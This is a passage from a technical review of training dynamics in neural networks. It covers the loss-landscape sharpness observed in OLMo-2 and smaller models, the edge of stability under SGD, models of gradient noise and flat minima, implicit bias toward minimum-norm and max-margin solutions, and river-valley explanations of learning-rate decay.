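They then measured critical sharpness in saved copies of OLMo-2, an openly published language model with 7 billion weights. Its developers first trained it on 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then on a selected mix of 50 billion. The critical sharpness fell rapidly at the start and rose throughout the rest of both stages. The learning rate was falling during this rise, which raised the threshold. One would expect this pattern if progressive sharpening continues in large models whenever sharpness is below the threshold.

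### From sharp to flat, or from flat to sharp?

In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 93 and 170 million weights and measured the largest eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian. The eigenvalues were high after the first update and then fell steeply, which they describe as contrary to progressive sharpening. They conclude that warm-up is necessary because only a low learning rate is stable while the landscape is sharp. When they cut warm-up to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled, and higher peak learning rates produced larger spikes. Over most of the range they tested, a higher peak rate needed a proportionally longer warm-up.

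Later in training, they kept the learning rate constant and compared batch sizes. After 20,480 steps, models trained with batches of 7.8 million tokens had a lower loss than those trained with batches of 0.49 million, but the loss rose more steeply when they moved the weights in a random direction. They describe this as a trade-off between the depth of a basin and its width, and attribute it to noise, which depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. To support this explanation, they show that dividing the learning rate by 16 gave nearly the same loss curve as multiplying the batch size by 16, or as dividing the learning rate by four and multiplying the batch size by four. The comparison of widths is less well controlled, because the large-batch models had read 16 times as much text and were at a different loss.

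| Study | Measure | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra and colleagues, small GPT-style models | Preconditioned sharpness | Warm-up, constant, decay | Falls, stays level, rises |
| Kalra and colleagues, OLMo-2 7B | Critical sharpness | Short warm-up, long decay | Falls early, then rises |
| Zhou and colleagues, early training | Largest Hessian eigenvalues | Very short warm-up, then constant | Fall steeply |
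| Zhou and colleagues, late training | Loss along a random direction | Constant | Wider with small batches, steeper with large ones |

Most of the disagreement disappears when the results are compared at the same stage of training. Both groups found an early fall in sharpness, as did Lee and Lee in image classifiers. Progressive sharpening comes afterwards. In OLMo-2, it continued while the falling learning rate raised the stability threshold. Zhou and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, so sharpness in their models had no rising threshold to follow.

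The late measurements also concern different quantities. The average rise in loss along a random direction depends on the trace of the Hessian, to which a few large eigenvalues may contribute very little. A basin could therefore become wider by this measure while the curvature in its steepest direction stayed at the threshold. Measuring both the average rise and the largest eigenvalue in the same run, at a constant learning rate, would test this.

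The two groups differ more on the role of warm-up. Zhou and colleagues argue that the landscape flattens early, which then makes a higher learning rate safe. Kalra and colleagues argue that the rising learning rate itself lowers the sharpness. Both could be true, since self-stabilisation lowers the sharpness whenever it is too high for the learning rate. The spikes after a very short warm-up look like an extreme form of the same process.

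### A value set by the learning rate

When a run is at the edge, the learning rate mostly determines its sharpness. In Wu, Ma and E's runs at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1, the final sharpness at each rate was nearly the same for Fashion-MNIST as for CIFAR-10. These values were enough to infer the learning rate but not the dataset. In Lee and Lee's experiments, three different architectures trained with the same optimiser also followed the same line at the edge.

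Low sharpness is therefore not necessarily evidence about the task or the solution. If networks trained at a higher learning rate are flatter and also generalise better, the flatness may be a by-product of the rate rather than the cause of the better generalisation. The rate can still affect what a network learns, because the boundary at 2/η changes the whole path through weight space. Cohen and colleagues left generalisation out of their study, partly because the best test results usually also require small batches.

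Sharpness also depends on when one measures it. In the small language models, it rose again when the learning rate decayed at the end of training. A checkpoint saved before the decay therefore looks flatter than one saved after it, even though the decay normally lowers the loss.

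## What gradient noise prefers

According to the usual account, the noise in SGD shakes the weights out of sharp minima until they settle in flat ones. Researchers have modelled this noise in three main ways: as heat, as a slow drift along the valley floor, and as an extra penalty in the loss. These models make different assumptions and predict that noise favours different solutions. The third implies that noise can also make a solution sharper.

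### Escape over a barrier

The heat model treats the weights as a particle that random collisions jostle about. It assumes that the noise is Gaussian, equally strong in every direction and equally strong everywhere on the loss surface. With small steps, SGD then behaves like a particle at temperature

T = ηs²/(2B)

where s² is the variance of one example's gradient in any single direction. The temperature depends on the learning rate and the batch size only through their ratio, η/B.

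To leave a minimum, the weights have to climb a barrier of some height ΔL. Hendrik Kramers worked out in 1940 how long a particle takes to do this. For one weight, the average wait in steps is about

(2π / η√(hk)) · exp(ΔL/T)

where h is the curvature at the bottom and k is the size of the curvature at the top of the barrier. Take a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 32, a barrier of 0.01, and let s, h and k all be 1. The average wait is then about 38,000 steps. Doubling the batch size raises it to about 23 million. Making the minimum four times as sharp only halves it, if the barrier stays the same height. In this model, escape depends mainly on how high the barrier is and only weakly on curvature.

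Curvature matters much more if the noise is stronger at sharper minima. If s² grows in proportion to h, doubling the curvature in the example cuts the wait from 38,000 steps to about 1,100. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama used similar reasoning in 2020 to argue that SGD exponentially favours flat minima.

The noise in SGD differs from heat in both size and direction. With squared error, the noise shrinks along with the loss and vanishes at an exact fit. Once SGD reaches a stable exact fit, it stays there, whereas a heated particle would eventually leave. The direction of the noise also depends on the current weights. In the two-weight network with output a·b·x, every example's gradient points along (b, a), so the noise moves the weights straight across the valley, not along its floor.

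Each batch also has its own curvature, which noise added to the gradient cannot reproduce. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, compared SGD on batches of 16 with full-batch gradient descent plus artificial noise. The sharpness settled below 2/η under SGD, but not under Gaussian noise that was equal in all directions or that matched the variance of SGD's noise for each weight. The only artificial noise that reproduced this came from randomly reweighting the training examples at each step, which changes the curvature as well as the gradient.

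Barrier-hopping is also extremely slow at low learning rates. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) point out that the number of steps it takes should grow like exp(1/η), where η is the learning rate. Because low learning rates can still lead to equally good solutions in experiments if training lasts longer, they looked for a mechanism that works inside a single basin.

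### Drift along the valley floor

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, had found such a mechanism for training with label noise. At every step they add a fresh random error to the training label, so the weights never come to rest. Their theorem assumes squared error and says that a point on the zero-loss set attracts the weights if and only if it is a local minimum, within that set, of

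(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f_w(xᵢ)‖²

If the loss is half the squared error, this is the trace of the Hessian at an exact fit. The weights first descend to the valley floor, then drift along it towards lower total curvature.

Noise that averages to zero can still cause a steady drift, for the same reason as in self-stabilisation. Weights that bounce across a valley drift towards where its walls are gentler. Here the bouncing comes from the noise rather than from steps that are too large, so the drift occurs even at learning rates far below the stability threshold.

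For the two-weight network, we can calculate the drift from the earlier rule that each step multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where r is the error. Without label noise, r goes to zero and the imbalance stops changing. If the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, r² averages about 0.25, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the imbalance halves about every 28,000 steps. A run that reaches the floor at (3, 0.33), where the sharpness is 9.1, then drifts towards (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2. Doubling the learning rate makes the drift four times as fast.

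The drift in this example doesn't change the network's predictions, but in other models it does. Blanc and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on 12 points in the plane. Without label noise, runs from different random starts fitted the points with noticeably different curves. With label noise, the runs produced simple curves because, by a second theorem, the drift removes any switch between bending upwards and bending downwards that the data don't require. They also tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error quickly fell to zero with and without label noise, but test error fell to zero only with label noise.

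Their proof covers about η^(−1.6) steps, in which the weights move only about η^0.4. In 2021, Damian, Ma and Lee joined many such short stretches to show that SGD with label noise approximately reaches a stationary point of the loss plus the penalty. Li and colleagues then derived the limiting path over η^(−2) steps, long enough for the weights to travel a substantial distance. Their analysis also allows noise of any covariance. With a learning rate of 0.01, and ignoring constants, the drift takes about 10,000 steps, while hopping over a barrier takes about 10⁴³.

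They also showed that the drift can reduce the amount of data a model needs. Suppose a linear rule depends on only κ of its d inputs, and the model represents each coefficient through products of weights. SGD with label noise can learn the rule from about κ·ln d examples. Gradient descent needs about d if it starts in the kernel regime, where a network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. For 10 relevant inputs out of 10,000, SGD with label noise needs roughly 90 examples and gradient descent needs 10,000, again ignoring constants.

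Ordinary training doesn't redraw the labels at every step, but Blanc and colleagues note that their procedure is equivalent to plain SGD on a dataset that contains every input twice, with one label slightly too high and the other slightly too low. They suggest that data hard to fit for other reasons might cause a similar drift, but they did not prove it.

### A penalty on batch gradients

The third model replaces the noise with its average effect. It starts from a fact about plain gradient descent. A step of finite size doesn't quite follow gradient flow. Barrett and Dherin showed in 2020 that it stays closer to gradient flow on a slightly different loss,

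L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

The extra term comes from requiring gradient flow on the new loss, M, to match a gradient descent step on L. Following this flow for a time η moves the weights by −η∇M + ½η²H∇M, to second order. This matches the actual step, −η∇L, if ∇M = ∇L + ½ηH∇L, and the right side is the gradient of the expression above.

Smith and colleagues extended the calculation to SGD. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, give the resulting loss as

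L + (η/4) · E‖∇L_B‖²

where L_B is the loss on one batch and E averages over the batches. The result assumes a low learning rate and batches that together cover the training set without repeats.

The average squared length of the batch gradients is the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the batch gradients. At a minimum the full gradient is zero, so the penalty disappears for full-batch descent. For SGD the variance remains, and the penalty favours minima where the batch gradients vary least. At an exact fit every batch gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero everywhere on the zero-loss set. Noise can therefore favour some minima over others only if some error remains.

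Label noise provides such an error. With one output, a batch size of one and label noise of variance s², the penalty on the valley floor equals (η/4)s² times the trace of the Hessian. Descending this penalty gives the drift that Blanc and colleagues found, but the two drifts agree only when there is one output.

### Fluctuation instead of sharpness

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, worked out what happens with several outputs. They studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another:

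f(x) = W_D ⋯ W₂W₁x

The labels follow a linear rule V (the "teacher") plus noise with covariance C, so y = Vx + ε. Many sets of matrices have V as their product, including some with arbitrarily high curvature. Xu and colleagues assume that SGD ends at the set with the smallest penalty from the third model, which is the set with the least gradient fluctuation. Under that assumption, they calculated the trace of the Hessian exactly and found that it depends on the teacher, the inputs, the depth and the label noise, but not on the starting point.

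With two layers, two inputs and two outputs, a teacher that copies the input, and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, their formula reduces to

tr H = √(2 tr C) · tr(C^(−½)) + 2 tr(C^½) · √(2 / tr C)

If both outputs have label noise of variance 1, both terms equal 4 and the trace is 8, the lowest possible for any exact copy of the teacher. If the variances are 1 and 0.01, the first term is 1.42 × 11 = 15.6 and the second is 2 × 1.1 × 1.41 = 3.1, so the trace is about 18.7. That is more than twice the minimum, although the flattest solution is still available and reproduces the teacher just as well.

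The weights themselves show why. Let the second layer multiply the two hidden values by p and q, and let the first layer multiply the two inputs by 1/p and 1/q. Every choice of p and q gives the right function, with

tr H = 2(p² + q²) + 2(1/p² + 1/q²)

If the label noise has variances 1 and v, the average squared gradient of a single example is

2(p² + vq²) + (1 + v)(1/p² + 1/q²)

For v = 1 the two expressions are identical, so reducing the fluctuation is the same as reducing the trace. For v = 0.01, the errors in the second output are small, so a large q adds little noise to the first layer's gradient. It also makes 1/q small, which reduces the noise in the second layer's gradient. The fluctuation is lowest at p = 0.84 and q = 2.67. Moving there from p = q = 1 lowers the fluctuation from 4.04 to 3.13, while the trace rises from 8 to 18.7.

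More generally, if the remaining errors are pure label noise, the fluctuation lies between the trace times the smallest noise variance and the trace times the largest. (The paper prints this inequality with the two quantities swapped.) The bounds coincide when all outputs are equally noisy, so SGD then ends at the flattest minimum. If the noise is unequal, we can infer little about one quantity from minimising the other. In the linear network, the trace grows at least as fast as the square root of the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest, and at most in proportion to that ratio.

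Xu and colleagues tested the prediction by training pairs of networks with equal and unequal label noise. A three-layer linear network reached the predicted minimum with equal noise and a much sharper one with unequal noise. The same contrast appeared in a small ReLU network that learned from another network, one trained on MNIST digits with noisy labels, recurrent networks, and a transformer with one attention layer. Solutions generally became sharper as the noise became more unequal, but the effect levelled off when the noise was extremely unequal. Xu and colleagues attribute this to training runs too short to reach the sharpest solutions.

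They also switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, and its sharpness stopped rising. This is good evidence that gradient noise was causing the rise. The progressive sharpening in earlier experiments also occurs under full-batch training, so it must have a different cause.

All these networks were small, and the experimenters chose the noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that language has the same imbalance, because words such as "the" are easier to predict than nouns and verbs. They also suggest that this might contribute to sharpening in transformers, but they did not test this on natural text. Their theory assumes a low learning rate and fairly stable training, so it does not cover the edge of stability.

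### The edge of stability with batches

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* already noted that the 2/η rule for full-batch training fails for SGD, whose sharpness stays lower, and lower still with smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano found a different quantity that does reach 2/η. They call it batch sharpness:

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E‖g_B‖²

Here g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one batch. The ratio measures the curvature of that loss in the direction the batch moves the weights.

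Batch sharpness can be much higher than ordinary sharpness. In Wu, Ma and E's one-weight example, the two training examples have curvatures of 0.2 and 3.8 at the minimum where the weight is 1, so the sharpness there is 2. For batches of one, the batch sharpness is (0.2³ + 3.8³)/(0.2² + 3.8²), or 3.79, because the example with higher curvature also has the larger gradient. This equals 2/η when the learning rate η is 0.53, close to the limit of 0.55 from linear stability analysis.

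In experiments with three kinds of image classifier trained on squared error, batch sharpness rose during training and then hovered around 2/η at every batch size tested. Ordinary sharpness stopped rising at the same time but at a lower level.

A quantity can hover near 2/η without limiting training. SGD with a fixed learning rate jitters even around a stable minimum, and Andreyev and Beneventano show that another ratio of gradients and curvature is then near 2/η whatever the curvature. To distinguish this jitter from a stability limit, they reduced the batch size during training. A smaller batch should make the jitter somewhat larger, but at a stability limit it should push the weights out of the region. When they made the change after batch sharpness had reached 2/η, the loss spiked and the sharpness fell to a new level. Before that point, the same change caused no spike. Ordinary sharpness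 was below 2/η throughout, so it can't explain the difference.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why ordinary sharpness settles lower, a difference they call the stochastic sharpness gap. They add noise to the theory of self-stabilisation. Let x be the displacement of the weights along the steepest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. One step changes x to

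−(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

where ζ is the gradient noise in that direction, with variance ν. Two things have to balance:

1. As in the central flow, the sharpness is steady when x² averages 2α/β, with or without noise. Here α is the rate at which descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness gradient (without its component along the steepest direction).
2. Each step multiplies the average of x² by (1 + ηy)² and adds η²ν. Without noise, the oscillation keeps its size if y = 0. With noise, it would keep growing unless y were negative.

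Solving for y gives a sharpness of about

2/η − ηβν/(4α)

The noise provides part of the oscillation that holds the sharpness down, so the sharpness balances at a lower value. Smaller batches have noisier gradients, which increases ν and widens the gap.

Liao and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, for which 2/η is 200. A fully connected network settled at a sharpness of 207.8 with full-batch training, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. At 190.8, each step multiplies x by −0.91, so without fresh noise the average of x² would shrink by about 18% per step. The gap between full-batch training and batches of 50 was much larger in a convolutional network, where the sharpness was 202 and 131 respectively.

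Mulayoff and Michaeli, by contrast, found that noise had almost no effect on the final sharpness with batches of 32 or more. One possible reason for the difference is that they measured sharpness at minima. Gradient noise is strong while the loss is falling, but it fades near an exact fit, and ν fades with it.

The two groups who studied the edge also disagree about how the gap depends on batch size. The theory predicts that the gap is inversely proportional to batch size, an exponent of −1. Liao and colleagues measured an exponent of −1.27 for the fully connected network, but Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law across their networks and learning rates. They disagree partly because Liao and colleagues measured the gap from the full-batch result of 207.8, while Andreyev and Beneventano measured it from 2/η. With the 2/η baseline, the gap in Liao and colleagues' network would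 be 9 for batches of 50 and negative for batches of 1,000, and no power law can fit a gap that changes sign.

The formula has not yet predicted the size of a gap from measurements. The rate α should be positive, but Liao and colleagues often measured a negative value, probably because they measured it at the oscillating weights rather than at the centre of the oscillation. Batch sharpness in their runs was about 183 for batches of 100, short of 200. They averaged the ratio over batches instead of dividing one average by the other, which may account for some of the shortfall. With cross-entropy loss, the convolutional network never reached the edge. Its sharpness peaked at around 95 and fell to about 15, regardless of batch size.

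At the edge of stability, with squared error, smaller batches lower sharpness. Well below the edge, noise moves the weights towards regions with less fluctuation, where curvature can be higher or lower depending on the errors that remain in the data.

### Training without noise

If gradient noise were essential for good generalisation, full-batch training would have to give worse results. Geiping and colleagues tested this with a residual network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. With the settings normally used for SGD, full-batch training did much worse, but they closed the gap in stages:

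| Training method | Passes through the data | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 300 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and a gentler warm-up | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty computed on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 95.68% |

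Gradient clipping shortens any step whose gradient exceeds a set length. The penalty comes from the third model. Geiping and colleagues computed it on fixed blocks of 128 images, and later on blocks of 32. Adding it to ordinary SGD hardly changed accuracy (95.81%), as expected if SGD already has a similar penalty built in.

About nine-tenths of the original gap between full-batch training and SGD disappeared before any penalty was added. With the usual settings, full-batch training takes only 300 steps, compared with 117,000 for SGD, and it is prone to sudden spikes in the loss. Most of its disadvantage therefore came from poor optimisation. Adding artificial noise didn't fix this. One kind raised the accuracy of the basic full-batch run to 79.25%, and another lowered it to 61.41%.

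These runs still had one source of randomness, the random flips and shifts applied to the images. To remove it, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained on that fixed set. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, and SGD reached 95.20% on the same images. Without altered copies, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its usual settings and 90.07% with a better learning rate.

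Random batches are therefore not necessary for good generalisation, at least for image classifiers of this kind. They still require far less computation, since the full-batch runs needed ten times as many passes through the data, plus extra work to compute the penalty. But the penalty depends on how the gradient differs from one block of images to another, which can't be recovered from the full gradient alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the effects of batches are unnecessary.

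Geiping and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction and saw that clipping and the penalty were both associated with a flatter surface. But the penalty acts on batch gradients, and Xu and colleagues later showed that lowering its value can raise the curvature. The improvement from 93.85% to 95.68% is evidence that the penalty helped, together with the higher learning rate it made usable, but it doesn't show that flatness was the reason.

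## Selection that curvature does not make: starting point, path and unfinished training

The starting point and path can determine which exact fit gradient descent reaches, even without noise and when all exact fits are equally flat. Some losses have no minimum, and even when one exists, large models usually stop training before they could reach it.

### Equally flat solutions

Suppose a model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has one training example, with input (1, 2) and correct output 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it exactly. The loss is ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and its Hessian has eigenvalues 5 and 0 everywhere. All the exact fits are therefore stable at learning rates below 0.4 and unstable at rates above it.

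The gradient is the error times the input, so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). From (0, 0), with a learning rate of 0.1, the first two steps take the weights to (0.5, 1) and (0.75, 1.5), and they approach (1, 2). From (5, 0), the error is already zero, so the weights don't move. From (0, 5), they approach (−1, 3). For the new input (1, 0), these three solutions return 1, 5 and −1.

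With more weights and examples, each gradient is a combination of the training inputs. Descent can't change the weights in directions perpendicular to all of those inputs, so it ends at the exact fit closest to the starting point. If it starts at zero, this is the minimum-norm solution, the fit with the shortest weight vector. Momentum and random batches don't change this result, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017). Adam changes it because it rescales the step for each weight. In the example, the second weight's gradient is always twice the first's, but Adam moves both weights equally, so from (0, 0) it approaches (1.67, 1.67).

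### The size of the initial weights

In a network with several layers, the size of the initial weights also affects the function it learns. Suppose each coefficient in the example is now a product of two weights, so that the output is u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂. Both u's start at α and both v's at zero, so the initial output is zero whatever α is. With very small steps, the coefficient of input xᵢ grows as

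uᵢvᵢ = (α²/2) · sinh(2xᵢs)

where s rises from zero until the network fits the example. The function sinh is almost a straight line near zero and grows exponentially further out.

| Initial size α | Final coefficients | Output for (1, 0) | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.00 | 500 |
| 1 | (0.66, 2.17) | 0.66 | 19.5 |
| 0.01 | (0.01, 2.50) | 0.01 | 20.0 |

When α is large, a small s is enough to fit the example, and the coefficients grow in proportion to their inputs. In this kernel regime, the network reaches the minimum-norm solution of the linear model. When α is small, both coefficients grow exponentially, the second at twice the rate of the first. The second coefficient fits the example almost alone, and the network ends near the solution with the lowest sum of absolute coefficients, (0, 2.5).

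None of these runs ends at the flattest solution. If u₁ and v₁ are equal, the coefficients (5, 0) fit the example with a sharpness of 10, half the sharpness of the solution reached from the smallest start.

Larger models are harder to analyse. According to Soudry and colleagues, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that when a matrix is learned as a product of factors with squared error, gradient descent finds the solution with the lowest sum of singular values, which tends to have low rank. The conjecture requires weights that start infinitely close to zero and infinitely small steps. Gunasekar and colleagues could not characterise the result without these conditions.

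The initial weights can also lead to a flat minimum when training has no preference for flatness. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, by Du, Hu and Lee, proves that in linear and ReLU networks, gradient flow keeps the differences between the layers' squared norms constant. If all the weights start small, the layers therefore stay balanced, which in the two-weight network leads to the flattest exact fit. Someone who measured only the final sharpness might conclude that training had selected for flatness.

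### A loss without a minimum

For a classifier, the loss may have no minimum. The logistic loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−u)), where u is positive if the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. If a linear classifier separates two classes perfectly, doubling its weights doubles every u and lowers the loss. The loss therefore approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit.

The curvature also approaches zero as the weights grow along any direction that separates the classes. For a single weight and an input of 1, it is 0.0066 at a weight of 5 and 0.000045 at a weight of 10. Flatness in the limit therefore can't determine which of these directions training follows.

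Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent nevertheless converges to one direction. After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector for which every u is at least 1, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The result holds for any starting point and any sufficiently low fixed learning rate.

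This happens because an example's pull on the weights is roughly proportional to e^(−u). An example with u = 10 pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with u = 20. The examples nearest the boundary therefore dominate the gradient, and as the weights grow, the sum of their pulls outweighs the starting point. The weight vector's direction is then a sum of positive multiples of those nearest examples alone. This is the condition for the largest margin, because turning the boundary away from one of them would bring it closer to another.

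Suppose one class contains the point (1, 0) and the other contains (0, −3). The maximum-margin classifier has w₂/w₁ = 1/3. With the loss e^(−u), which behaves like the logistic loss when u is large, very small steps from (0, 0) give

w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ⅓ ln(1 + 9t)

where t is now the number of steps times the learning rate. The ratio w₂/w₁ is 0.44 at t = 1,000 and 0.39 at t = 1,000,000, while the loss falls a thousandfold. A run from (5, 0) has ratios of 0.43 and 0.39 at the same times. Unlike in least squares, the starting point eventually stops mattering, but the direction converges only as fast as 1/ln t.

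Slow improvement of this kind may explain why further training can help after a network has fitted its data. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes. Between passes 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the validation error from 9.1% to 8.9%. The validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, as the theory predicts, because growing weights make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes. The experiment is only suggestive, because the theorem covers linear classifiers and some cases where only one layer of a network is trained.

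The result also depends on the loss function and the optimiser. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) found that losses with heavier, polynomial tails don't lead to the maximum margin. With a loss of 1/u, for instance, an example with twice the u of another always has a quarter of its weight in the gradient, so distant examples continue to influence the direction. In Soudry and colleagues' experiments, Adam also separated the classes but did not reach the maximum-margin direction.

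For linear classifiers, the margin links training to test error without involving flatness. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that, by standard bounds, classifiers with large margins generalise well.

### Loss that settles while the weights keep moving

Weight decay can also leave a loss without a usable minimum. If the length of a weight vector has no effect on the function, the gradient of the training loss is perpendicular to that vector, so it can't cancel the pull of weight decay towards zero. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves that the gradient of the combined loss can then be zero only if the vector is zero. Weight decay shortens the vector, which raises the curvature, while each perpendicular step lengthens the vector slightly. The two effects on length can balance while the weights keep changing.

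Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, tested whether the weights of larger networks settle where the gradient is zero. They trained the image classifier ResNet-101 on ImageNet with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 30 passes. Within each stage the loss levelled off, but the length of the full gradient stayed roughly the same. In a run at a constant rate of 0.01, they saw no clear progress after about 50 passes, and the gradient still hadn't shrunk after 300. Estimation error doesn't explain this, because the estimated length levelled off at about 0.7 as they increased the sample to 160,000 images. They found the same pattern in Transformer-XL, a language model.

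The gradient did go to zero when they trained a residual network on CIFAR-10, which the network could fit completely. Most experiments on sharpness use small image classifiers like this one, where the assumption that training ends at a minimum is closest to true.

The distribution of the weights can settle even if the weights themselves never do. A distribution over weight settings is stationary, or an invariant measure, if weights drawn from it have the same distribution after a training step. For example, with the loss ½w², a learning rate of 0.1 and gradient noise with variance 1, each step multiplies w by 0.9 and adds noise with variance 0.01. The variance V of w is therefore stationary when V = 0.81V + 0.01, which gives V ≈ 0.053. The weight keeps moving, typically about 0.23 from the minimum, while the average loss stays at about 0.026.

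Zhang and colleagues proved that if the initial weights are small enough for weight decay to keep them bounded, the average change in loss per step over n steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the loss is low, or even that its long-run average has a limit. There may also be many stationary distributions. According to *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022), runs from different starting points can be expected to have different long-run averages in weight space, although some statistics of the learned function may agree.

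This also explains why lowering the learning rate η reduces a loss that has levelled off. The loss levels off when two effects of each step cancel. Moving downhill lowers the loss by an amount proportional to η, while overshooting and noise raise it by an amount roughly proportional to η². Halving η halves the first effect but quarters the second, so the loss falls.

### The river valley

Language model training usually stops because the budget runs out. Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) point out in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* that these models are rarely trained on the same text twice and finish far from zero loss. Many are now trained on a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which raises the learning rate, keeps it constant for most of the run and then lowers it quickly. The loss falls slowly while the rate is constant and drops sharply during the decay.

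*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the drop in loss with a landscape shaped like a river valley. The river is a curve along which the gradient points in the flattest direction of the Hessian, and steep walls rise on either side. The loss is the height of the river at the point nearest the weights, plus the height of the weights above that point. A high learning rate moves the weights quickly downstream but keeps them high on the walls.

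A simple example is the loss ½x² − 0.1y, where the river runs along x = 0. It has no minimum, because the river descends forever. Let the gradient noise across the valley have variance 40, and start two runs on the river at height zero. After 500 steps:

| Learning rate | Height of river | Average height above river | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.50 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

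The first run has the higher loss but has travelled ten times as far. If both runs then slowly lower their learning rates to zero, their height above the river nearly vanishes, and the first run finishes with a much lower loss than the second.

For noise of variance s² and a low learning rate η, the average height above the river is about ηs²/4 for each steep direction. (This value comes from a direct calculation for a quadratic valley; the theorem in the paper gives twice as much.) The steepness of the walls cancels out, because steeper walls keep the weights closer to the river but raise the loss more for the same distance.

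Wen and colleagues suggest that the valley comes from differences in how predictable words are. In their toy language, each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and a city's contribution to the total curvature is proportional to 1 − Σp², where the p's are the probabilities of its names. This is 0 if everyone has the same name and 0.5 if half have one name and half another. The loss is therefore flat along directions that correspond to predictable facts and steep along those that correspond to uncertain choices. In the toy model, the constant phase mainly taught the predictable names, and the decay improved the probabilities of the uncertain ones.

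### Evidence for and against the river

To test the valley picture on a real model, Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and measured the loss along straight lines between checkpoints. Between two checkpoints from the phase with a constant learning rate, the loss dipped in the middle, as it would between points on opposite walls of a valley. Between checkpoints from the start and end of a decay of that rate, it fell smoothly. Belloni and colleagues found both patterns in a language model with 160 million weights and in a small image classifier.

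Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, compared weight averaging with longer training. From one checkpoint of a language model, they ran four short learning-rate decays on separate portions of data and averaged their final weights. They also trained one longer run on all of that data. The averages beat the individual short runs, but the longer run beat every average. This fits the river picture, in which averaging brings the weights down from the valley walls but only further training moves them downstream.

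They also plotted the loss in a plane defined by the total movement during the decay and by ten individual optimiser steps. At the start of the decay, a valley ran along the direction of the total movement. This is a little surprising, since the decay is supposed to carry the weights down the walls. Belloni and colleagues found that the weights moved in a steeper direction early in the decay than just before it. The two results are compatible if the decay follows directions of intermediate steepness, but then the picture of a single flat river between steep walls is too simple.

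More direct evidence comes from experiments, described in *AMUSE* (2026), that confined updates to certain directions. Updates along only the steepest directions failed to reduce the training loss, while updates along only the remaining directions still reduced it.

The drop in loss is weaker evidence, because it doesn't require a river. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reproduces it with a general bound for SGD on convex losses, which curve upwards or stay straight in every direction. The bound shows a clear drop only if the gradients don't shrink to zero, and Zhang and colleagues observed that they don't in large networks. Real losses are not convex, and the models were trained with AdamW rather than SGD, but Belloni and colleagues found that at nearly every point they sampled, the downhill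 direction pointed at least partly towards the final weights, as it would on a convex loss. The two explanations are compatible, since the loss ½x² − 0.1y, which has a river, is convex.

A valley of constant width also can't account for the rise in sharpness when the learning rate falls. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses a more flexible loss, c(y) + ½a(y)x², in which the curvature a of the walls varies along the river. Averaged over the fluctuations in x, the weights move along the river as if its height were

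c(y) + (ηs²/4) · ln a(y)

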